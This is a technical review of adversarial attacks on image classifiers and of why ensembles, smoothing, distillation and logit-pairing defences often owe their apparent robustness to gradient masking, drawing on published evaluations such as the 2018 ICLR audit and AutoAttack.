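# Ensembles, regularisation and smoothing as defences against adversarial inputs: which gains are real and which come from gradient masking

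## Adversarial inputs, how robustness is measured, and what gradient masking is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda, reproduced in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019). GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, labels the original correctly. After someone adds a pattern too faint for a person to see, it labels the altered version a gibbon with high confidence. Researchers have fooled models other than neural networks in the same way, including logistic regression, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

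Many proposed defences against adversarial inputs combine several models (ensembles), add penalties during training (regularisation) or average over noise (smoothing). Papers often reported high accuracy under attack, but the accuracy fell, sometimes to zero, when somebody ran a better attack. In other cases part of the gain held. To tell a real gain from an apparent one, a reader needs to know exactly what the attacker may do and to understand gradient masking, a particular way in which a robustness test can go wrong.

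### What the attacker may do

An image classifier takes an image x, which is just a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each class. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the list has 3,072 numbers: 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. The raw scores are the logits, z₁(x), z₂(x) and so on. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest one. The usual measure of error on an image whose true class is y is the cross-entropy loss:

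$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The loss is near zero when the network gives almost all the probability to the right class, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image to raise the loss on that image.

An adversarial change to an input has to be limited in size, since otherwise an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. In the usual formulation, given in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a changed input x′ is an adversarial example for x if the classifier gets x′ wrong and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. For images, the most common distance is the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ distance). Pixel values run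 from 0 to 255, so the customary CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8.

Real attackers seldom face such a limit. Someone trying to get an indecent picture past a filter can change each pixel by more than eight steps, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the bounded setting matches real threats poorly. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones, and that a precise limit allows experiments to refute claims of robustness.

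The threat model also includes what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A defence that draws new random numbers for each input may keep those numbers secret, but not the distribution they come from.

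### Attacks with and without the gradient

Most attacks follow the input gradient, the list that gives for every pixel value the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. For a small change δ the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)$$

If no pixel may move by more than ε, the last term can reach at most ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. The attacker gets there by moving every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

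$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that neural networks behave almost linearly in their inputs, and that in a linear model with thousands of inputs, many tiny shifts in harmful directions add up to a large change in the output. In one of their tests, a maxout network (a type of neural network then in use) misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with average confidence of 97.6%. The attack needs only one gradient computation.

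When the loss curves, the slope at the starting point is a poor guide to what lies eight steps away. Projected gradient descent, PGD, therefore takes short steps and recomputes the slope after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here α is the step size, S is the set of allowed changes, and Π is a projection that moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. The attack usually begins at a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack which uses only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture was reasonable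 for the networks they had tested, but these results don't justify extending it to networks with misleading gradients.

An attacker can also fool a defended model without its gradient, because adversarial examples transfer. An image that fools one network often fools another with a different architecture and different training data. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that uses this. The researchers had Amazon's and Google's online services train classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, then attacked them using only the labels they returned. With 800 label queries they trained a substitute model, ran FGSM on it with a large budget of 0.3 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1), and submitted the resulting images to both classifiers. Amazon's misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%.

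Query attacks use the target's outputs directly instead of relying on a substitute model. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the image and measuring how the probabilities change, or can try random changes and keep those that help. If the target returns only a label, the attacker can start from a misclassified image and move along the decision boundary towards the original. These attacks are slow, and according to Carlini and colleagues it is not unusual for them to need more than 100,000 queries. Since none of them needs access to the defended model's gradient, they can serve as a control when testing with attacks that do.

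### Adversarial training, the yardstick

The defence with the best record so far trains the network on the attack. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a single problem with two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD on every image against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary training data. By Danskin's theorem, this update reduces the outer objective if the functions are smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds in practice, because real networks have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum.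 Even so, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

For CIFAR-10 they trained with seven PGD steps at a budget of 8/255. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. A network of the same kind reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered that accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. Most of this robustness held up three years later under a stronger suite of attacks, when the model still classified 44.04% of images correctly. A defence that claims to do better has to beat roughly that figure at the same budget.

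### Why measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound

If a classifier still gets 458 of 1,000 test images right under a PGD attack, its true robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is 45.8% or lower. The other 542 are definite failures, because either the classifier was already wrong or PGD found an adversarial example. PGD found none for the 458, but a better search might. Further attacks can therefore lower the estimate but never raise it.

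Checking every possible change to an image is infeasible. If each pixel value can move up to eight steps up or down, it has 17 settings, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but a deliberate attacker may find one easily. A mathematical proof, called a certificate, can give a lower bound on robustness, but proofs for arbitrary networks often require too much computation, even for networks of modest size. As of 2019, networks designed for provability had demonstrated far less robustness than the best unproven defences appeared to have.

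So everything depends on how hard the tester tries, and the tester is usually the person who built the defence. To take some of the discretion away, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, fixed a suite of four attacks with no settings to tune. They called it AutoAttack, and it counts an image as broken if any one of the four breaks it:

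- A version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It begins with a step of twice the budget, halves the step whenever fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss (or when progress stops altogether), and resumes from the best point so far. It runs for 100 steps.
- The same procedure on a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, a gradient attack that searches for the nearest misclassified point instead of the point with the highest loss, again with nine target classes.
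- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries and no gradient at all.

The different loss in the second attack deals with a simple numerical failure. Multiply all the logits of a network by 1,000 and every decision stays the same, but the probability of the chosen class moves so close to 1 that the slope of the cross-entropy loss rounds to exactly zero in the computer's arithmetic. PGD then has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein's replacement divides the gap between the true class and its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit:

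$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{rival}} - z_{\text{true}}}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

The rival is the wrong class with the highest logit, and "first" and "third" refer to the ranking of all the logits. The value is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong. Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant doesn't change the value. One CIFAR-10 model in the survey had 79.67% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack but 40.22% against the whole suite, and another fell from 89.48% to 0.00%.

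AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and for 13 of them the drop was more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test for new defences, and a fixed suite of attacks cannot anticipate every design. In the same year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they studied. These defences came from leading conferences, and their designers had already tested nearly all of them with attacks tailored to the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used existing techniques but chose the loss and the component to target case by case, and they concluded that this work cannot be automated. A good AutoAttack score is therefore still an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, though a tighter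 one than most.

### Why ensembles, penalties and smoothing might help

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, in the hope that a change which fools one member will leave enough of the others correct to outvote it. Voting adds little protection if adversarial inputs transfer between members, because the members then make the same mistakes. A white-box attacker can also treat the whole ensemble as one large model and follow the average of the members' gradients.

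A regularisation penalty is a term added to the training loss to discourage some property of the network, such as large weights or steep input gradients. Penalising input gradients should reduce the damage from an attack because, under the first-order approximation behind FGSM, the attacker can raise the loss by at most ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. But this approximation holds only near the training point, so training can lower the penalty by making the loss flat exactly there but steep a little further out.

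The kind of smoothing that matters most here replaces the classifier's answer for a single input with an average of its answers over many noisy copies of that input. The noisy copies of two nearby images largely overlap, so the average cannot change abruptly between them. Other methods, also called smoothing, soften the probabilities that the network learns to output, and they have a weaker rationale.

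Ensembles, regularisation and smoothing can each make a classifier more robust, but they can also damage the gradient that a standard attack follows while leaving the classifier as fragile as before. Results under PGD look the same in both cases.

### Gradient masking

Papernot and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that "construct a model that does not have useful gradients". Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Its output jumps from one label to another, with no slope in between. An attacker can still build a smoothed version of the classifier, find adversarial examples for that version, and use them against the original. They made the same point about defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened outputs.

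*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of obfuscated gradients, its term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation with no derivative, such as rounding, or because its arithmetic is unstable. Stochastic gradients vary between evaluations because the defence makes random choices when it classifies, so a slope computed for one choice is a poor guide for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation. The slope of a chain is the product of the slopes of its links, and a product of many factors can become extremely small or extremely large.

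Rounding shows the effect in one dimension. Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 1, and a smooth classifier gives class B the probability σ(20(x − 0.52)), where σ is the logistic function. Inputs above 0.52 go to class B and inputs below it to class A. An input at 0.47 has true class A, and the attacker has a budget of 0.1. The loss has a slope of about 5.4 there, so FGSM raises the input to 0.57. The probability of B is then 0.73, and the attack succeeds.

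We can now add a "defence" that rounds the input to the nearest tenth before it reaches the classifier. The input 0.47 becomes 0.5, as does every number near it, so a small change in x has no effect on the output and the slope is exactly zero. FGSM multiplies the budget by the sign of the slope, so it leaves the input unchanged, and so does PGD, even after a hundred steps. (If PGD starts at a random point within the budget, it succeeds only when that point is already past the boundary, which is one time in ten.) The old adversarial example, 0.57, still works, even though these results make the defence seem close to perfect. It works better than before, because it now rounds to 0.6, for which the classifier gives class B a probability of 0.83.

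The rounding has moved the decision boundary from 0.52 to 0.55. Rounding can move the boundary by at most half the rounding step. Class A inputs between 0.42 and 0.45 become safe because the attacker can no longer push them across the boundary, but class B inputs between 0.62 and 0.65 become vulnerable. These effects cancel if inputs are equally common on both sides, and the only real change is that the gradient the attacker usually relies on is now zero.

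Athalye and colleagues get around shattered gradients with the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker computes the output with the defended model unchanged, including the rounding, but computes slopes with the part that breaks the gradient replaced by a similar smooth function. Rounding hardly changes its input, so the identity function is a suitable replacement. In the example, the smooth classifier's slope at the rounded value 0.5 is about 8. This is not the defended model's true slope, but because it is positive, the attacker moves up to 0.57. For images, the approximation makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. The replacement has to be limited to the slope computation, because Athalye and colleagues found that using it for the output as well made the attack many times weaker, or useless.

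For stochastic gradients the remedy is expectation over transformation, EOT. Write r for the defence's random choices. The attacker wants to fool the model on average over r, and the slope of an average is the average of the slopes:

$$\text{average slope} \approx \frac{\nabla_x f_{r_1}(x) + \dots + \nabla_x f_{r_n}(x)}{n}$$

Here r₁ to rₙ are separate random draws, and f with one of these as a subscript is the defended model's output under that draw. Before each step, the attacker computes the gradient n times with fresh draws and follows the mean. A small n is often enough; ten sufficed against one of the defences described below. When the obstacle to computing gradients is a long chain of computation that projects the input onto a set of natural-looking images, the attacker can change variables and search directly among the images that the projection leaves unchanged, or apply BPDA to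 the entire chain.

### The 2018 audit

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially, each under the threat model that the defence's designers had chosen.

| Defence | Form of masking | Accuracy left |
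|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of pixels | shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations (rounding, compression, patching) | shattered, partly random | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | 55% |
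| Adversarial training | none found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | 15% |

The rows can't be read as a ranking because the datasets and perturbation budgets differ. Defense-GAN was tested on MNIST, which is by far the easiest dataset. Most of the CIFAR-10 figures are for a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), but the one for cascade adversarial training is for only half that.

Bit-depth reduction, one of the input transformations, is a full-scale version of the toy example. It rounds pixel values to a coarse scale, and BPDA with the identity function bypassed it. Thermometer encoding is a more elaborate kind of rounding, in which a pixel value of 0.66 becomes the string 1111110000. Its designers knew that ordinary gradients would fail on it and wrote a special attack, which left 50% accuracy, but BPDA reduced accuracy to 0%. They had also trained a version adversarially with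 their special attack and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced that to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had learned to resist a weak attack, so adding the encoding left it less robust.

Random resizing shows how a weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. The defence enlarges the picture by a random amount, up to about a tenth, and pads it at random to a fixed size. Its designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of patterns, found 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over the full range of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten tries.

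Nine papers from one conference are a small, selected sample. Still, all nine had passed review and claimed defences that could resist an attacker with full knowledge, and the two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training.

### Warning signs

Readers can often spot signs of gradient masking in a paper's own tables. Each sign is a case where an attacker with strictly more freedom does worse than a more restricted one, which can only happen if its attack is flawed.

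A one-step attack that beats a many-step attack is a sign of gradient masking. PGD with a single full-length step is essentially FGSM, so an attacker who may take twenty steps should never do worse. If FGSM succeeds more often, PGD is probably getting stuck at a local maximum of the loss. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network falls as expected, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

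*Transfer or query attacks beat white-box attacks.* An attacker who knows the weights can still use a transfer attack, so knowing them cannot put the attacker at a disadvantage. On Mądry and colleagues' network, adversarial examples from an independently trained copy left 64.2% accuracy, a much weaker result than the direct attack's. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, the designers' own evaluation found the reverse, with transferred examples reducing accuracy to 67% and the white-box attack leaving it at 80%. Papernot and colleagues had already seen this reversal in a digit classifier that they trained on FGSM examples at a small perturbation budget. At a larger budget, direct attacks succeeded 43.29% of the time and attacks through a substitute model succeeded 71.25% of the time.

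If blind random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses, something is badly wrong with the gradients, because random guessing is very weak in the thousands of dimensions of an image. In a linear model with 3,072 equally important inputs, a random pattern of pluses and minuses typically changes the output by about 1/55 (one over the square root of 3,072) as much as the gradient's pattern does. Even the best of 100,000 random patterns achieves less than a tenth of the gradient's effect. Square Attack is stronger than blind sampling because it keeps changes that help, but it should still lose to gradient attacks as a rule. In Croce and Hein's results, k-winners-take-all clearly fails this test. That defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input make the output jump. Two gradient attacks left its accuracy at 39.99%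 and 32.34%, and FAB did not break a single image, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%.

*An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero.* An attacker with no limit can replace the image with one of another class, so a successful attack always exists. Even at a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, which reduces a ten-class classifier to chance accuracy. If accuracy levels off well above chance as the budget grows, the attack has stopped working at that point. For the same reason, a larger budget should never lower the attacker's success, and a clearly larger one should raise it noticeably.

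These signs show that the attack was too weak and the reported accuracy is therefore too high, but they don't show by how much, and a model that displays one may still have real robustness. For example, Square Attack reduces the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 88.56%, slightly lower than the 90.57% left by the gradient attacks. The third sign is therefore technically present, yet the network keeps 88.50% accuracy against the whole AutoAttack suite. A gap of two points calls for a better attack, while one as large as that of k-winners-take-all casts doubt on the whole robustness claim.

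Gradient masking can also occur in networks without a deliberate defence. *MUTEN* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2021) took ordinary networks, made several copies of each with slightly altered weights or neurons, and had standard attacks follow the average gradient of the group. The attacks' success rates rose by up to 45 percentage points. Some of the original networks' apparent resistance had therefore come from gradient masking, so even the undefended baseline in a comparison can look more robust than it is.

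The absence of warning signs does not rule out gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues point out that query attacks do badly against models that make random choices, so white-box attacks can outperform them on a randomised defence even when its gradients are masked. A tester whose attacks are all equally weak will also see no warning signs, so Carlini and colleagues advise trying any new attack on a model built to be breakable. They describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient", and note that some of the strongest defences they know do not meet every item on it.

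## Smoothing the outputs: defensive distillation, label smoothing and logit pairing

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), and it looked strong for several months. Much of its apparent strength came from very large logits, which cause the numerical failure that AutoAttack's second loss is designed to avoid.

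### How defensive distillation works

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a small one, by training the small network on the probabilities that the large one produces. The defensive version keeps both networks the same size. It relies on a softmax with an extra constant T, the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between the logits before the exponential magnifies them, so the probabilities come out more even. The procedure has four steps:

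1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at that temperature, and keep its probabilities as soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same shape, the student, on the same images with the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
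4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the student to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues gave two reasons why defensive distillation should help. The first is that soft labels carry information about which classes resemble each other, which should stop the student from fitting individual training images too tightly. The second is that, for fixed logits, the slopes of the probabilities shrink as the temperature T rises, which they proved. They expected this lower sensitivity to persist when T was set back to 1, because changing the temperature does not change the weights, but they called this an intuition that needed further analysis. The weakness in this argument is that it assumes fixed logits, and a network trained at a high temperature learns different ones.

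Their test used an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. It uses the network's gradients to estimate which pixels most raise the score of a chosen wrong class and lower the others, sets those pixels to an extreme value, and repeats until it succeeds or has changed 112 input values. They attacked 100 test images from each dataset, targeting all nine wrong classes for each image. On MNIST the attack succeeded in 95.89% of attempts against an ordinary network and 0.45% against a student trained at T = 100. On CIFAR-10 its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Raising the temperature seemed to cause the drop. On MNIST the attack succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24.67% at T = 5 and 1.34% at T = 20. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

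These results were remarkable for a defence that requires one extra round of training and no extra computation at test time. Papernot and colleagues argued that it "does not start an arms race between defenders and attackers", since attackers who knew about it would have no obvious way to use that knowledge.

In the original defensive distillation experiments, the average size of the gradient at T = 100 was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. The paper presented this as evidence of a smoother classifier. But the experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest number with full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, so most of the gradients had underflowed, meaning they were too small to store accurately.

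### A logit gap of 8 becomes a gap of 800

In a two-class problem, an ordinary network trained at T = 1 might give the right class a logit 8 higher than the wrong one. The wrong class then has probability 1/(1 + e⁸), or about 0.0003. A student trained at T = 100 needs about the same probabilities to reach the same loss, but its softmax divides every logit by 100, so it learns a gap of about 800.

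At test time nothing divides the logits any more, and the softmax receives the full 800. The wrong class's probability should be about e⁻⁸⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁴⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold at all is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. (64-bit arithmetic wouldn't help, because it gives out near 5 × 10⁻³²⁴.) If g is the gap between the two logits, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

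$$\nabla_x L = -\,p_{\text{wrong}} \, \nabla_x g$$

Because the probability rounds to zero, the gradient is zero for every pixel, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. In exact arithmetic the attack would have worked, since FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and even a gradient of 10⁻³⁴⁷ has a sign.

The student is no harder to fool, because its logits are 100 times larger than the ordinary network's but also change 100 times as fast when the image changes. Suppose the ordinary network's logit gap starts at 8 and shrinks by 1 each time the attacker moves every pixel one step in the harmful direction. The student's gap starts at 800 and shrinks by 100 per step, so both gaps reach zero after eight steps.

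Real networks behave much like this. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) summed the absolute values of the logits for each image. The average sum was 5.8 for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

### Carlini and Wagner's attacks

Carlini and Wagner first repaired the attack by dividing the distilled network's logits by T before the softmax and computing gradients from the result. With two smaller changes, the attack reached the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images at T = 100, altering about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of images and needed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation made things worse, but it suggests that any benefit was very small.

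Computing gradients from the logits instead of the softmax output is not enough by itself to break defensive distillation. The original few-pixel attack treats every change in a logit as equally important. If a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and a very unlikely class's logit by 15, the attack passes over the pixel, even though that class remains very unlikely. Distillation multiplies these irrelevant differences by about 100. The attack therefore had two faults, and a tester who fixed only the vanishing gradient might have concluded that the defence worked.

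In a longer paper a month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner built attacks on a loss that needs no probabilities:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

Here t is the class that the attacker wants. The inner part is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, and the attack lowers this difference until the target's logit is the highest. The constant κ sets the margin by which the target's logit must exceed the others. At κ = 0, f stops falling once the target's logit matches the highest of the others. The attacker minimises the size of the change plus a constant times f, and searches for the smallest constant that works. Because f uses the logits without passing them through an exponential, large logits cause no underflow. Carlini and Wagner also compared seven candidate losses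 on ordinary networks, and cross-entropy, the usual choice, did worst. Its gradient is tiny around a confidently classified image and about a million times larger near the adversarial example, so no single constant suits the whole search.

The new attacks reached their target on every image, for both datasets and all three distance metrics. The table shows the average change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

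| Dataset and measure of change | Ordinary network | Distilled at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, number of pixels | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, largest change to a pixel value | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, number of pixels | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, largest change to a pixel value | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST but understates the CIFAR-10 result, where two of the three distances nearly doubled. Still, a distance of 0.023 is well inside the customary budget of 8/255 (0.031), and with only one distilled network per dataset, it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from distillation. On MNIST, at least, none of it comes from the temperature. They trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation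 (−0.05) between temperature and the Euclidean distance to an adversarial example, although the old attack failed more often as the temperature rose.

A transfer attack would have exposed defensive distillation without any of this work. Carlini and Wagner computed adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and raised κ to make the network misclassify them by a wide margin. With κ at about 20, nearly all of them also fooled a second ordinary network. κ had to reach 40 before all of them fooled a distilled network.

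*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that distillation also stopped FGSM. Zero gradients at first seem to explain this, but Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by T, and they could not say why. FGSM's failure is little evidence that the defence works, since their own attack under the same distance measure succeeded every time. A year later the designers accepted that attackers could evade defensive distillation, and *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) proposed a modified version.

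### Label smoothing and penalties on the logits

Label smoothing also replaces the hard labels, but with fixed numbers instead of a teacher's probabilities. Papernot and colleagues tried a version with a target of 0.9 for the right class and 0.01 for each of the nine wrong ones. With hard labels, the training loss keeps falling as the logit gap grows, whereas with these smoothed labels it is lowest at a gap of ln(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5. Label smoothing therefore works against the saturation that distillation causes at test time, and it shouldn't make gradients underflow.

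It doesn't provide much protection either. On MNIST, the few-pixel attack still succeeded 86% of the time against a network trained with smoothed labels, down from 95.89%. Other researchers had found that label smoothing partly resists FGSM, and Papernot and colleagues suggested that it stops cheap one-step attacks but not stronger iterative ones. A defence like that has a small gain at best. (Label smoothing can play a different part within adversarial training, which comes up later.)

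Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, moved the penalty from the labels to the logits. Their simplest method, logit squeezing, adds a penalty on the size of the logits to the training loss. A second, clean logit pairing, splits each batch of m unaltered images into random pairs and penalises the difference between their logits:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda \, \frac{2}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m/2} \left\| z(x_i) - z(x_{i+m/2}) \right\|^2$$

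The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The two images usually belong to different classes, so pairing their logits is odd, and Kannan and colleagues had meant it only as a control experiment. To their surprise, it gave high accuracy under attack on MNIST and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They guessed that it worked by keeping logits small, and then tested logit squeezing, which does this directly. Both methods add little computation because training involves no attacks, whereas adversarial training with ten attack steps takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

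Both penalties have the same weakness as defensive distillation, except that they encourage the network to shrink its logits rather than enlarge them. Dividing all the logits by ten sharply reduces both penalties but leaves every decision, and every adversarial example, unchanged. The cross-entropy term opposes this shrinking, so training has to settle on a compromise, but neither penalty requires the network to move its decision boundaries away from the images.

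Adversarial logit pairing, the third method, has a better rationale. It adds a term to adversarial training that penalises the difference between the logits of an image and those of its own adversarial version x̃:

$$\text{adversarial training loss} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\| z(x_i) - z(\tilde{x}_i) \right\|^2$$

Plain adversarial training teaches the network to give both images the same label. It contains no information that the altered image is closer to its original than to any other image of the class, and the extra term supplies this. Kannan and colleagues reported these accuracies under white-box attack:

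| Dataset and budget | Adversarial training | With adversarial logit pairing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.2% | 96.4% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 44.4% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 3.9% | 27.9% |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the result in the last row made the paper well known. Training took about six days on 53 graphics cards, including three backups. The results showed no obvious sign of gradient masking, because transfer attacks left 46.7% accuracy and the white-box attacks were stronger, as expected. But the gain on ImageNet was more than seven times the gain on either small dataset, and the attacks were short, with at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. Moving a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget takes at least eight such steps in the same direction, which leaves few steps for changing direction.

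Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet models that Kannan and colleagues had released. They kept the same perturbation budget but ran PGD for many more steps, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. They also pointed out that the original claim covered only targeted attacks, where the attacker must produce one particular wrong class. This is harder than producing any error, so resisting such attacks is weaker evidence of robustness. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released, so strictly the 0.6% and the 27.9% describe different networks.

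Mosbach and colleagues (2018) found in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that logit squeezing and clean logit pairing made it harder for PGD to find adversarial examples but provided no real robustness. Adversarial logit pairing provided some, especially when combined with adversarial training, though much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. It is the only one of the three methods that trains on adversarial examples, so its gain probably comes mostly from adversarial training, with perhaps a little from the pairing.

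### The same fault without a defence

Zero gradients can arise unintentionally, even in classifiers with no defence, as Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found in *Busting the Paper Ballot*. The classifiers decide whether the small oval beside a candidate's name on a US ballot is blank or marked. The team trained six standard models, none taken from a real voting machine: a linear support vector machine with 2,001 parameters, three convolutional networks (the small SimpleCNN, ResNet-20 and VGG-16), and two vision transformers, CaiT and Twins, with about 56 million parameters each. One greyscale training set held 42,679 images of clearly blank or clearly filled ovals. A second added 423,703 artificial marks close to the borderline between the two.

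The clear cases are so easy that all six models classified almost every one correctly, and some models became as confident as numerical precision allows. Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank ovals and counted how often the whole gradient was zero at the first step. For ResNet-20 trained on the clear cases, it was zero on all 1,000 ovals. For SimpleCNN, it was zero on all 500 marked ovals and none of the blank ones, and for the support vector machine it was never zero.

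They traced the cause by hand for two similar-looking artificial marks. ResNet-20 gave the first mark logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The gap of 97.8 gives the losing class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, below the smallest full-precision number, and the computed gradient was zero. The second mark had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which give a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ and a usable gradient. PyTorch, the software they used, makes the problem worse because by default it computes convolutions with fewer digits on recent Nvidia hardware. Turning that off slows training about tenfold and doesn't fix the problem. Starting the attack at a random point doesn't reliably fix it either, because the gradient can vanish again after the first step.

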